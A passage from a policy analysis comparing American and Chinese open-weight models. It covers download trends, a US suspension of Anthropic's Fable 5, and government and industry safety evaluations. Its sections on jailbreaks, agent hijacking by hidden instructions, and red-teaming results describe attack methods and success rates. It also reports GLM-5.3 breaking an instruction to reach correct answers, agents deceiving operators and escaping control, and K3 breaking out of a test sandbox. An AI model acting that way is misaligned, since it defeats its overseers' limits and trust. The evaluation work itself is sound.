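People who download models behaved differently. Llama's total rose from 324 million downloads in September 2025 to 476 million in March 2026, although no new generation of Llama came out in that time. In May 2026, an almost two-year-old version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was still the most downloaded model of its size. That ranking uses lifetime totals, however, which favour older models. Qwen gained about 617 million downloads between September and March, four times as many as Llama. This fits the earlier evidence that Qwen grew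 mainly by attracting newcomers.

Two things make it hard to treat the gap as a test of a restriction. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, so people who wanted recent American weights could still get them. A rule covering every American developer would have blocked those models too, and might have led more users to switch to Chinese ones. But Chinese laboratories released a series of strong models that summer, and some Llama users would have moved to them even if Meta had kept publishing. Lambert and Brand's data cover only open models, so they cannot show how many users moved to Muse Spark or another closed service.

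Muse Glimmer did not quickly reverse Meta's decline. By The Stochastic Parrot's count, Meta's monthly downloads in September 2026 were about a fifth lower than a year earlier. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), runs on a computer with a single graphics card. It could replace a small Qwen model on a laptop, but not a model the size of Kimi K3.

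Meta has also withheld models from the European Union. Its licences for Llama 4 and for the versions of Llama 3.2 that can read images grant no rights to people or companies based there. Comparing Europe with other regions could have shown how users respond to losing a model, but Lambert and Brand's download counts do not show where users live. They include 17.9 million downloads of one of the excluded models, Llama 3.2 11B Vision, but do not show what Europeans used instead.

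### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to it. Officials had learned of a report that Amazon researchers had got around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 but kept access to all its other models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

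Z.ai began rolling out GLM-5.2 the day after the order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*, and announced the open release on 16 June. In *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, Gordon (2026) quotes the company telling its followers that it believed in "a different path" from models that can suddenly become unavailable.

On 3 August the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published a letter to the administration from five Democratic senators, including Adam Schiff, Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner. They argued that if Washington can cut off American models without warning, companies and governments "may hedge by adopting Chinese or other foreign models instead," and asked whether officials had considered that their actions might encourage this. Such a loss of trust could affect people who never used Fable 5. As evidence,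 the senators cited a rough doubling of Z.ai's share price and Hugging Face's reliance on a Chinese model. A share price reflects what investors expect, and neither fact shows how many customers left American models.

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal website, compares model developers' shares of the text users sent to models on OpenRouter. The table below groups its figures.

| Developer | 2–8 June, before Fable 5 | 9–15 June, Fable 5 available for about three days | 23–29 June, Fable 5 suspended |
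|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| Z.ai (GLM-5.2 only) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 59.1% |
| Others | 0.2% | 0.1% | 4.8% |

GLM-5.2 seems to have taken users mostly from other Chinese models, although the post concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost. By the post's own figures, the other four Chinese developers lost 8.5 percentage points between the second week and the last, more than GLM-5.2 gained, while Anthropic lost 3.1. The five Chinese developers together had about two-thirds of the traffic both before and after the suspension.

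Anthropic's total traffic on OpenRouter also held up. The platform was growing quickly, so use of Anthropic's models could rise even if their share fell. They handled about 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before Fable 5 came out and 5.6 trillion in the last week of June, when Fable 5 was unavailable. Most customers evidently kept using Anthropic's other models.

The same figures suggest that traffic moving from Anthropic explains at most about a sixth of GLM's growth. Z.ai's traffic, including its older GLM-5.1 model, rose from about 0.4 trillion tokens in the second week of June to 2.3 trillion in the last week, a gain of 1.9 trillion. Anthropic's traffic fell by 0.3 trillion over the same period.

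But Anthropic might have kept growing with the platform. If it had kept its 20.7% share of the 32 trillion tokens OpenRouter handled in the last week, it would have had 6.6 trillion, a trillion more than it did. Then up to half of Z.ai's gain could have come from Anthropic. Anthropic's loss would be larger if Fable 5 had continued to attract users.

Daily traffic figures suggest that users came to Z.ai for its new model, GLM-5.2, rather than because Fable 5 was suspended. GLM-5.1, its older model, handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, and less than that on each of the three days after the suspension, including the Monday. Its traffic jumped to 231 billion on 16 June, the day Z.ai announced the open release of GLM-5.2, and most users moved to the new model within days. Some of these users may still have come from Fable 5, since GLM-5.1 may have been too weak to replace it.

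Small changes in the post's table mean little, because the author may have left smaller developers out of the early totals. The eight developers' shares add up to almost 100% in the first two weeks but only 95% in the last, although OpenRouter offers 446 models. As with Qwen's rise, shares can also change because usage grows rather than because users switch models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which uses OpenRouter data up to April, finds that only 35.8% of applications used two or more models in the latest month.

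### Why the Fable 5 case is hard to interpret

GLM-5.2 would probably have been popular even without the suspension. Louie notes in *TAI #210* that it scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' index of test results, up from 40 for GLM-5.1 ten weeks earlier. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's customers could still use, scored 56. Chen and Soni reported for Reuters on 2 July that GLM-5.2 cost about a sixth as much as closed American models and ranked above Anthropic's models on OpenRouter. That ranking compares individual models, so Anthropic could still have had more traffic across all its models.

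Chinese models have made larger gains when no American model became unavailable. A study by the research organisation RAND, cited by Chen and Soni, used website traffic in 135 countries and found that Chinese models' share rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek launched R1 in January 2025. The biggest gains were in developing countries and those close to Beijing. On OpenRouter, Chinese models had been ahead for weeks before the order. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that they had led for 30 consecutive weeks as of 22 November, so their lead began in late April or early May.

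Another American model, GPT-5.6, was hard to get during the last days of the suspension. On 26 June OpenAI released it only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that officials approved a broad launch by 8 July. Some of the interest in GLM-5.2 may have come from people waiting for GPT-5.6, and the June figures do not distinguish them from Fable 5 users.

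The suspension was too short to show what large companies would do. Tiezhen Wang, formerly of Hugging Face, told Chen and Soni that companies usually need several months to move or upgrade their AI systems. Few companies could have come to depend on Fable 5, which had been available for only three days, and many probably waited for its return. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the model returned with a new filter that blocked harmless coding requests more often and sent them to Opus 4.8, and that subscribers would soon have to pay extra for the model. If some users stayed away in July, these changes might explain it as well as the suspension does.

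The biggest difference from a release restriction is that Fable 5 was closed. It cost $50 per million output tokens, compared with $3.48 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, according to Gordon. People who paid that much wanted the best model rather than a cheap one, and the next best was another Claude model. They had never had the weights, so they didn't lose the ability to modify the model or run it privately. Opus 4.8 would be a worse replacement for someone who lost an open-weight model, because it doesn't offer those abilities.

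The case also provides some evidence about how much harm a restriction prevents. Anthropic retested the weaknesses described in Amazon's report and found that older and cheaper models could identify the same software flaws, as could Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could also write the one working attack in the report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the suspension kept nobody from that capability, because anyone could get it from a Chinese model.

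### What happened when American open models arrived

The releases of OpenAI's gpt-oss and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super are the reverse case, in which American models were added. If American open models mainly attract people who would otherwise use Chinese ones, a strong new American release should slow the growth of Chinese models.

Both models were unusually popular for their size. Lambert and Brand measure this with the relative adoption metric, which compares a model's downloads with those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size and age. They prefer comparing with the tenth-ranked model to comparing with an average because one very popular model can make an average useless. In one class of small models, one such model raised the average to about ten times the median.

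gpt-oss-120b had 21.5 million downloads 180 days after its release. The tenth-ranked model with 100 to 250 billion parameters had about 1.06 million at that age, so the score is

> 21.5 million ÷ 1.06 million ≈ 20.3.

Nemotron 3 Super had 5.2 million downloads after 60 days, against a benchmark of about 470,000, for a score of 11.0. At the same age, gpt-oss-120b had scored 13.7. Among Chinese models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B scored 6.7 at 60 days and MiniMax's M2.1 scored 0.7.

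The scores look more impressive than they are because this class has few strong competitors. By May 2026, gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads, and the next most downloaded model had 6.1 million. Four of the other nine models in the top ten were Mistral models from 2024. Chinese developers' most popular models are mostly smaller or much larger. The scores also have the weaknesses of download counts described earlier.

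Still, the scores are good evidence that users want American weights. People adopted both models quickly, even though the best Chinese open models had led the quality rankings since late 2024. Some of those users may have been waiting for a model from an American company.

There is little sign that the new American models drew users away from Chinese ones. The Chinese lead in total downloads grew from 23 million in August 2025, the month OpenAI released gpt-oss, to 428 million in March 2026. Qwen's monthly downloads rose from 87.5 million in December to 153.6 million in February, helped by the release of Qwen3.5. The new American models may have slowed this growth a little, but that would be hard to see in a rising total.

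OpenAI's open models had 79 million downloads between July 2025 and March 2026, while Chinese models gained about 1.05 billion over the year to March. If every one of those OpenAI downloads had been of a Chinese model instead, Chinese models would have gained at most about 7.5% more. Blocking gpt-oss would therefore have changed the Chinese total only slightly among developers and researchers who download models, whatever the diversion ratio. It could have mattered much more to particular users, such as an American bank that had been waiting for a domestic model.

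Low prices have not been enough to attract users to hosted American open models either. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*, a Turkish news report from December 2026, says that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was free on OpenRouter and reached the top ten with 4.33 trillion tokens in a week. DeepSeek's leading model handled 100 trillion. That model cost less than one cent per million input tokens, so choosing Nemotron saved users almost nothing.

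Amazon published its first open-weight model around the same time. UA.News reports that American developers' models accounted for 19% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week to 3 December, up from 17% over the previous two weeks. The increase is too small, and came too soon, to attribute to Amazon's release.

### When a closed model refused to help

Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in, described earlier, is the clearest case of an American company choosing a Chinese model because an American model's safeguards blocked its work. The team switched from Claude to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own servers.

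According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the analysis covered more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacking AI agents and took hours instead of days. The credentials in the records never left the company because the model ran locally. Both benefits came from having the weights, so an American open-weight model would have offered them too. gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super were available, and Hugging Face did not explain why it chose GLM-5.2 instead. Quality is a likely reason, since Louie reports that only closed models scored higher on Artificial Analysis' index.

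Hugging Face added that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised security teams to test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it. If a rule prevented new American open-weight releases, a team following this advice would have to choose between an ageing American model and a newer Chinese or European one. The ageing model may not be enough for security work, because attackers may be using the latest models.

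### Where displaced users would go

Many businesses that lost an American open model would probably pay for a closed American service, although that would not help those that need the weights. *State of AI* finds that companies accept high prices for critical work, while hobbyists and people running automated development tasks choose cheaper models. Closed services also have a larger share of OpenRouter's users than of its tokens. In the week of 5 to 11 October, Chinese developers received 48% of requests, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3%, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026).

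Llama's continuing downloads suggest that older American weights suit those users better, at least for a while. These weights work better for stable tasks such as sorting documents than for coding agents, whose users adopted GLM-5.2 within days of its release.

Switching to European models is the hardest outcome to assess. After the Fable 5 order, Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Gordon that companies and governments would look at France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere and capable Chinese models. European models make sense for some customers. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Chen and Soni that some clients and regulated industries in Europe and the United States may refuse Chinese models at any price.

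But intentions stated within weeks of the order are weak evidence, and recent adoption suggests otherwise. European models gained 98 million downloads in the year to March 2026, less than a tenth of what Chinese models gained. By that spring, OpenAI's few open models were getting more downloads each month than all the models Mistral had ever published.

Some users would also choose other American companies or build their own models. Gordon reports that after losing Mythos 5, Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for cyber defence, and that South Korea was funding Korean-language models. Japan had that option because the order affected only one company. A rule covering all American open-weight developers would leave closed American services available, but no American supplier of new weights.

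Chinese models are most attractive to people who need open weights and recent capabilities, as Hugging Face did. They are also the cheapest option for many hosted users, but the analyst Poe Zhao told Chen and Soni to expect "partial routing, not overnight replacement." For example, a company might send routine work to GLM-5.2 and keep Claude for the rest.

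## What NIST's evaluation of DeepSeek found

On 30 September 2025 the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It found the DeepSeek models less capable, more expensive for similar work and much easier to misuse. The comparison of Chinese and American models was the first of its kind, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

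Opponents of release restrictions can cite these results as evidence that users who switched to Chinese models would be using less safe ones. The strength of that evidence depends on which American model DeepSeek's models are compared with. A restriction would take away open-weight models, and of the four American models tested, only OpenAI's gpt-oss has open weights.

### How CAISI ran the tests

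President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study the most advanced Chinese models and publish its evaluations. According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI must also assess how widely people use foreign AI, how vulnerable it is to attack, and whether it carries "malign foreign influence." NIST asked the models about Chinese politics because of this mandate.

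CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, which made the company famous in January 2025, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1, the newest of the three. It also tested four American models, OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some are public, and CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies and keeps them private.

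CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on local machines instead of sending requests to DeepSeek's service. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, writes that CAISI ran every model this way. But it probably did so only for DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Opus 4.

Local weights are the right thing to test when judging a restriction, because a firm that lost an American open model would download a Chinese one or rent it from a host, and would get roughly what CAISI tested. The results are a weaker guide to DeepSeek's own app. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI warns that a developer's online service may perform differently, especially on security and safeguards. The tests also don't cover what DeepSeek does with its customers' data, since CAISI sent the company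 no data.

However, the method may favour closed models. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in 2026, it accessed the American models online and left their developers' filters on for the safety tests, while the Chinese models had only the safeguards they had learned in training. If CAISI did the same in 2025, part of the safety gap between GPT-5 and DeepSeek comes from filters that downloaded models don't include, whether Chinese or American.

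### Performance and cost

The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where NIST reports that the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. The difference was often much larger. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 solved about 84% more than V3.1 (73.5% versus 40.0%). The American and DeepSeek models scored about the same on science and general knowledge, according to the security news site iHLS.

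CAISI's software engineering scores were lower than the scores developers had reported for their own models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* attributes the difference to chance and to differing tools and computing budgets. Comparing the models' scores is therefore more informative than any single score, as long as CAISI tested all the models in the same way.

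CAISI found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1, a model of similar ability, across 13 performance benchmarks. DeepSeek's list prices were lower, but Ticong explains that CAISI counted the whole cost of finishing a task, including retries and calls to other software.

GPT-5-mini is a closed model, so this result is more relevant to the diversion ratio than to safety. A firm that only sends prompts to a host and wants the lowest bill could have replaced gpt-oss with GPT-5-mini instead of V3.1, but a firm that needs the weights could not. By contrast, Demirer and colleagues found that open models were much cheaper than closed ones. Prices per token don't account for how many tokens a model needs to finish the work, which may explain some of the disagreement.

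The American models' cost advantage did not last. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and found it more cost-efficient than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

### Jailbreaks

CAISI gave the models overtly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak. R1-0528, which NIST calls DeepSeek's most secure model, responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

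Ticong reports similar ranges, 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models, covering requests about topics including phishing and malware. NIST's figure for DeepSeek's most secure model is 94%, below her range, so the two sources probably summarise the tests differently.

NIST's 94% figure covers only one common jailbreaking technique. An American laboratory that had trained its models to resist that technique would score well without necessarily resisting others. For GLM-5.2, CAISI instead tried 30 public jailbreaks and used the most effective one for each model, which is a fairer test. It also began to measure how much relevant detail each response contained, because a model can comply with a request and still give an answer that is useless to a criminal. NIST's announcement gives only the share of requests answered.

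Even so, a gap of 86 percentage points is hard to explain away. DeepSeek's safeguards gave little protection against a technique that was already widely known. They would matter most to a company that offers DeepSeek through a public chatbot and relies on the model to refuse harmful requests, since someone who has the weights can remove the safeguards altogether.

### Agent hijacking

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as reading email or running programs. Attackers can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in what it reads. NIST found that such attacks worked on average 12 times as often against agents built on R1-0528 as against agents built on the American "frontier" models it tested. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login credentials.

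Ticong reports that DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. In one set of tests, V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model wrote none, according to Daily Security Review.

A ratio such as 12 can mislead when the smaller number is close to zero. On the login codes, R1's rate was about nine times the American rate of 4%, a difference of 33 percentage points. If the American rate had been 2%, the ratio would have doubled to more than 18, but the extra risk to a firm choosing R1 would have been almost the same.

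The hijacking result matters most to ordinary businesses, because the victim of a hijacked agent is usually the firm running it. That firm has no reason to remove a safeguard that protects it. How much it would lose by switching to DeepSeek depends on what it uses the model for. CAISI attacked every agent in its tests, but a model that only sorts a company's own archive is unlikely to encounter an attack and can't send a password anywhere.

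CAISI reported that in a later public competition to hijack AI agents, attackers succeeded at least once against every frontier model, including the American ones. It repeated, however, that DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable than the leading American models.

### Communist Party narratives

CAISI also asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and checked the answers for inaccurate or misleading claims that match Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models made four times as many such claims as the American reference models.

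The rates were low in absolute terms. According to Ticong, V3.1 matched misleading narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. Because CAISI ran the weights itself, DeepSeek must have trained this behaviour into the model rather than added it with a filter on its website. Anyone who downloads the model gets the same behaviour until they retrain it.

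Researchers outside the government found a similar pattern. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared 7,200 answers from R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high to 1,200 questions drawn from Chinese-language news, each asked in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. R1's answers contained substantially more state propaganda. Human annotators helped with the scoring, but GPT-4o did much of it, so one OpenAI model was scoring another's answers.

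*Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) reports that five Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek and Qwen, failed to give accurate information 60% of the time when asked about false claims promoted by Beijing. That is much higher than CAISI's 12%, but the two figures measure different things. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, built its prompts around the false claims and tested chatbots that users reach online.

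Osmonbekov (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English (*'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*). A Chinese-speaking user who moved from an American model to DeepSeek would see more of these narratives, but would already have seen some.

### What the results show about gpt-oss

NIST's announcement doesn't list separate scores for gpt-oss. CAISI published some of them in December 2025, when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot. The table uses CAISI's percentages of tasks solved to compare gpt-oss with V3.1 and the stronger closed model on each benchmark.

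| Benchmark | What it tests | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Better of GPT-5 and Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known software flaws | 42.2 | 36.7 | 66.7 |
| Cybench | Hacking challenges | 49.5 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 42.6 | 54.8 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 85.5 | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in many languages | 77.7 | 82.2 | 87.7 |
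| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 71.2 | 79.3 | 86.9 |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 82.3 | 86.2 | 91.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 72.9 | 77.6 | 91.9 |

The American lead disappears among open models. DeepSeek's V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks, including by 12 percentage points on software bugs. On this evidence, a developer who lost access to gpt-oss and switched to V3.1 for coding would have a better model. This supports the view that some displaced users would choose a Chinese model on quality alone.

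gpt-oss won only the two hacking benchmarks. If officials had blocked it to keep hacking tools from criminals, the best DeepSeek model available that September would have been a weaker substitute. The restriction would therefore have had some benefit, though perhaps a brief one. By November, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, well above gpt-oss, but it still trailed gpt-oss on Cybench, at 40.0%.

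It is harder to establish whether gpt-oss is safer than DeepSeek's models. NIST gives a single jailbreak figure, 8%, for the "U.S. reference models" and doesn't say which models are in that group. If the figure is an equally weighted average of all four American models, gpt-oss could have answered at most 32% of the malicious requests (4 × 8%, with the other three refusing everything). That is about a third of R1-0528's 94%, so gpt-oss would be clearly safer. If the group leaves gpt-oss out, the 8% is no evidence about it.

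The hijacking result is even more doubtful because NIST compares DeepSeek with American "frontier" models. That word usually means the most capable models, and gpt-oss was well short of GPT-5 in the table above, so the average could include only closed models. For the political questions, NIST again uses the phrase "reference models".

An evaluation meant to inform a decision about open weights would have reported how gpt-oss compared with V3.1 on every safety test. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), by Cisco's security researchers, makes a similar comparison of eight open-weight models, including V3.1 and the smaller version of gpt-oss.

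NIST updated its announcement on 20 November without listing the changes, but the headline results stayed the same. Axios had reported the 35% cost difference, the 12-fold hijacking rate and the fourfold rate of narratives on 3 October, and *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* (Werner, 2025) had reported the same headline findings on 2 October.

NIST also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models on model-sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Ticong adds that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries on OpenRouter in its first four weeks, about 25% more than the American open-weight model in the comparison received in its first month.

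The American model gpt-oss had more than twice as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1, based on CAISI's comparison of both with Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi K2 Thinking had 10% as many first-month downloads as R1 and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss.

### Objections to the evaluation

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." The phrase "adversary AI" drew attention in South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). The label is odd for a standards institute's test results, and the Commerce Department has a stake in the outcome because it promotes American technology abroad. Members of Congress quickly cited the results. Axios quotes Representative Darin LaHood saying they confirmed that Chinese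 models are "easier to subvert."

Lutnick sounded more certain than the researchers. Daily Security Review and iHLS report that the researchers called their findings preliminary and limited to what they had tested, and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the findings as "interim." NIST left that caution out of its announcement. Lutnick's claim that American AI "dominates" is true of the closed models in the table, but not of gpt-oss on most benchmarks.

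CAISI's stake in the result doesn't make its measurements wrong, and its later work is some reassurance that it doesn't exist only to discredit Chinese models. It has since published findings that favour Chinese developers, including V4's lower costs and its judgement that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out.

The choice of tests is a more serious problem. Winsome Marketing, a marketing agency, points out in a blog post that CAISI's choice of benchmarks and American models shaped its conclusions. The agency has no particular expertise in AI testing, but the point is sound, and the missing scores for gpt-oss are an example. The agency also objects that outsiders can't reproduce private benchmarks, and that deciding what counts as a Communist Party narrative takes editorial judgment.

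The secrecy is useful because developers could train their models to pass a published test, but it makes the jailbreak and hijacking figures harder to check. Outsiders can run similar tests, as Cisco did, but they can't confirm the 94% figure if CAISI keeps its questions private. The public benchmarks are easier to check because DeepSeek's weights are public and don't change, so any laboratory can rerun them on the same models CAISI used, even years later.

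CAISI also tested only one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, though builders of derivatives overwhelmingly chose Qwen and few adapted DeepSeek's models. The September evaluation did not measure how easily someone can jailbreak or hijack a Qwen model. DeepSeek was a better choice for studying hosted use, because its models led open-model use on OpenRouter for part of 2025.

The three models are also out of date. CAISI evaluated their successor, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. R1's weaknesses still matter to firms that built on it, since old weights stay in use, as Llama's continuing downloads show. But a restriction passed now would push people toward whichever Chinese model was best at the time. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models, so a firm that switched to it in the summer of 2026 would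 have faced a smaller risk than the DeepSeek figures suggest.

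## Safety tests of later Chinese models and of American and European open models

DeepSeek's 2025 models did poorly on safety tests compared with GPT-5 and Opus 4. The gap may reflect the developer, the models' age or the closed services' extra filters rather than nationality. If DeepSeek's training caused it, someone who loses an American open-weight model can choose Qwen instead. But the American model had the same weakness if the cause was a lack of extra filters.

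Since then, government laboratories have tested models from Z.ai and Moonshot, and security firms and academics have tested Chinese open models alongside American and French ones. These tests partly separate the effect of a model's nationality from the effects of its developer, its release date and the openness of its weights.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, three weeks after Z.ai released it. In the security and safeguard tests, CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with four closed American models (GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus) and two open Chinese models (DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6). It did not include an American open-weight model.

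To test for hijacking, CAISI ran each model as an agent in a simulated office, where it used tools to read invented emails, calendar entries and documents. Some of these contained malicious instructions. CAISI had collected 31 attacks from public sources and used separate practice scenarios to choose the strongest for each model. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2, a large change from the DeepSeek models CAISI tested in 2025.

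A developer can train a model to resist attacks that are already public, so CAISI also used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide it.

Switching to a somewhat less robust model may matter more than the difference in scores suggests. In the public hijacking contest, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse was not true. An attacker who has prepared attacks for a robust closed model can therefore often reuse them against a less robust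 one.

CAISI also sent the models 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak. The jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. With only 30 requests, one answer changes the score by more than three percentage points.

GLM-5.2 behaved differently when the request did not state a malicious purpose. It refused none of ten longer tasks that involved developing attacks on known software flaws. Security teams also develop such attacks to find out how serious a flaw is, so this leniency helps both defenders and attackers.

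GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters on, which gave those models an advantage. The filters may explain some of the gap in biology. A Claude customer who switched to GLM-5.2 would lose the filters, but someone running gpt-oss on their own machine already works without them.

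### Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3

CAISI's reports on two other Chinese models contain little about safety. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers only capability and cost, and its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking adds only a test of censorship. K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, the same as R1-0528's, but with only 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions since its earlier DeepSeek evaluation, so these figures are not comparable with the ones in that report.

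FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, tested the safeguards of DeepSeek's V4 Pro in May 2026 through DeepSeek's online service. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model blocked every harmful request made directly, but that attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. The group tested only V4 Pro, so the result does not show whether an American open model would have done better.

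CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly assessed Kimi K3 and published the results four days before Moonshot released the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks or carry out offensive operations in the tests. K3's hosting arrangements limited the assessment to a small selection of tests. The institutes also switched off the American models' filters to measure the most those models could do, so the assessment cannot show whether the American models would have refused more often in normal use.

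Irregular, an AI security firm, had a similar result with Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none of Irregular's 13 offensive scenarios. In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular advises firms to check how reliably such a model follows restrictions before giving it more access.

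The three models in these results, from two Chinese developers, all complied with requests for offensive cyber work. But neither government assessment reports how often gpt-oss or another American open-weight model refuses the same tasks, so this compliance could be specific to Chinese models or common to open models in general.

Reuters counted at least 20 studies documenting deception, concealed failures and attempts to get around restrictions by agents using Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The article says agents at American companies had escaped their operators' control, but there was no evidence that Chinese agents had. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* later reported that K3 had broken out of a UK AISI test environment,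 though it did not try to breach other companies' websites.

### Open models from three countries in one test

In November 2025, Cisco's security researchers published results for three Chinese, four American and one French open-weight model, all tested with the same method. The government assessments lack such a comparison.

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* first tested each model with 1,024 single prompts drawn at random from Cisco's private collection. It then had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo try to lead the models toward one of 96 harmful goals in conversations, most of them five to ten exchanges long. It counted an attack as successful if the model produced harmful content, revealed confidential information or got around its restrictions.

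The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower numbers are safer.

| Country | Developer | Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Alibaba | Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| China | DeepSeek | V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| China | Z.ai | GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| United States | Meta | Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| United States | Microsoft | Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
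| United States | OpenAI | gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| United States | Google | Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |
| France | Mistral | Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |

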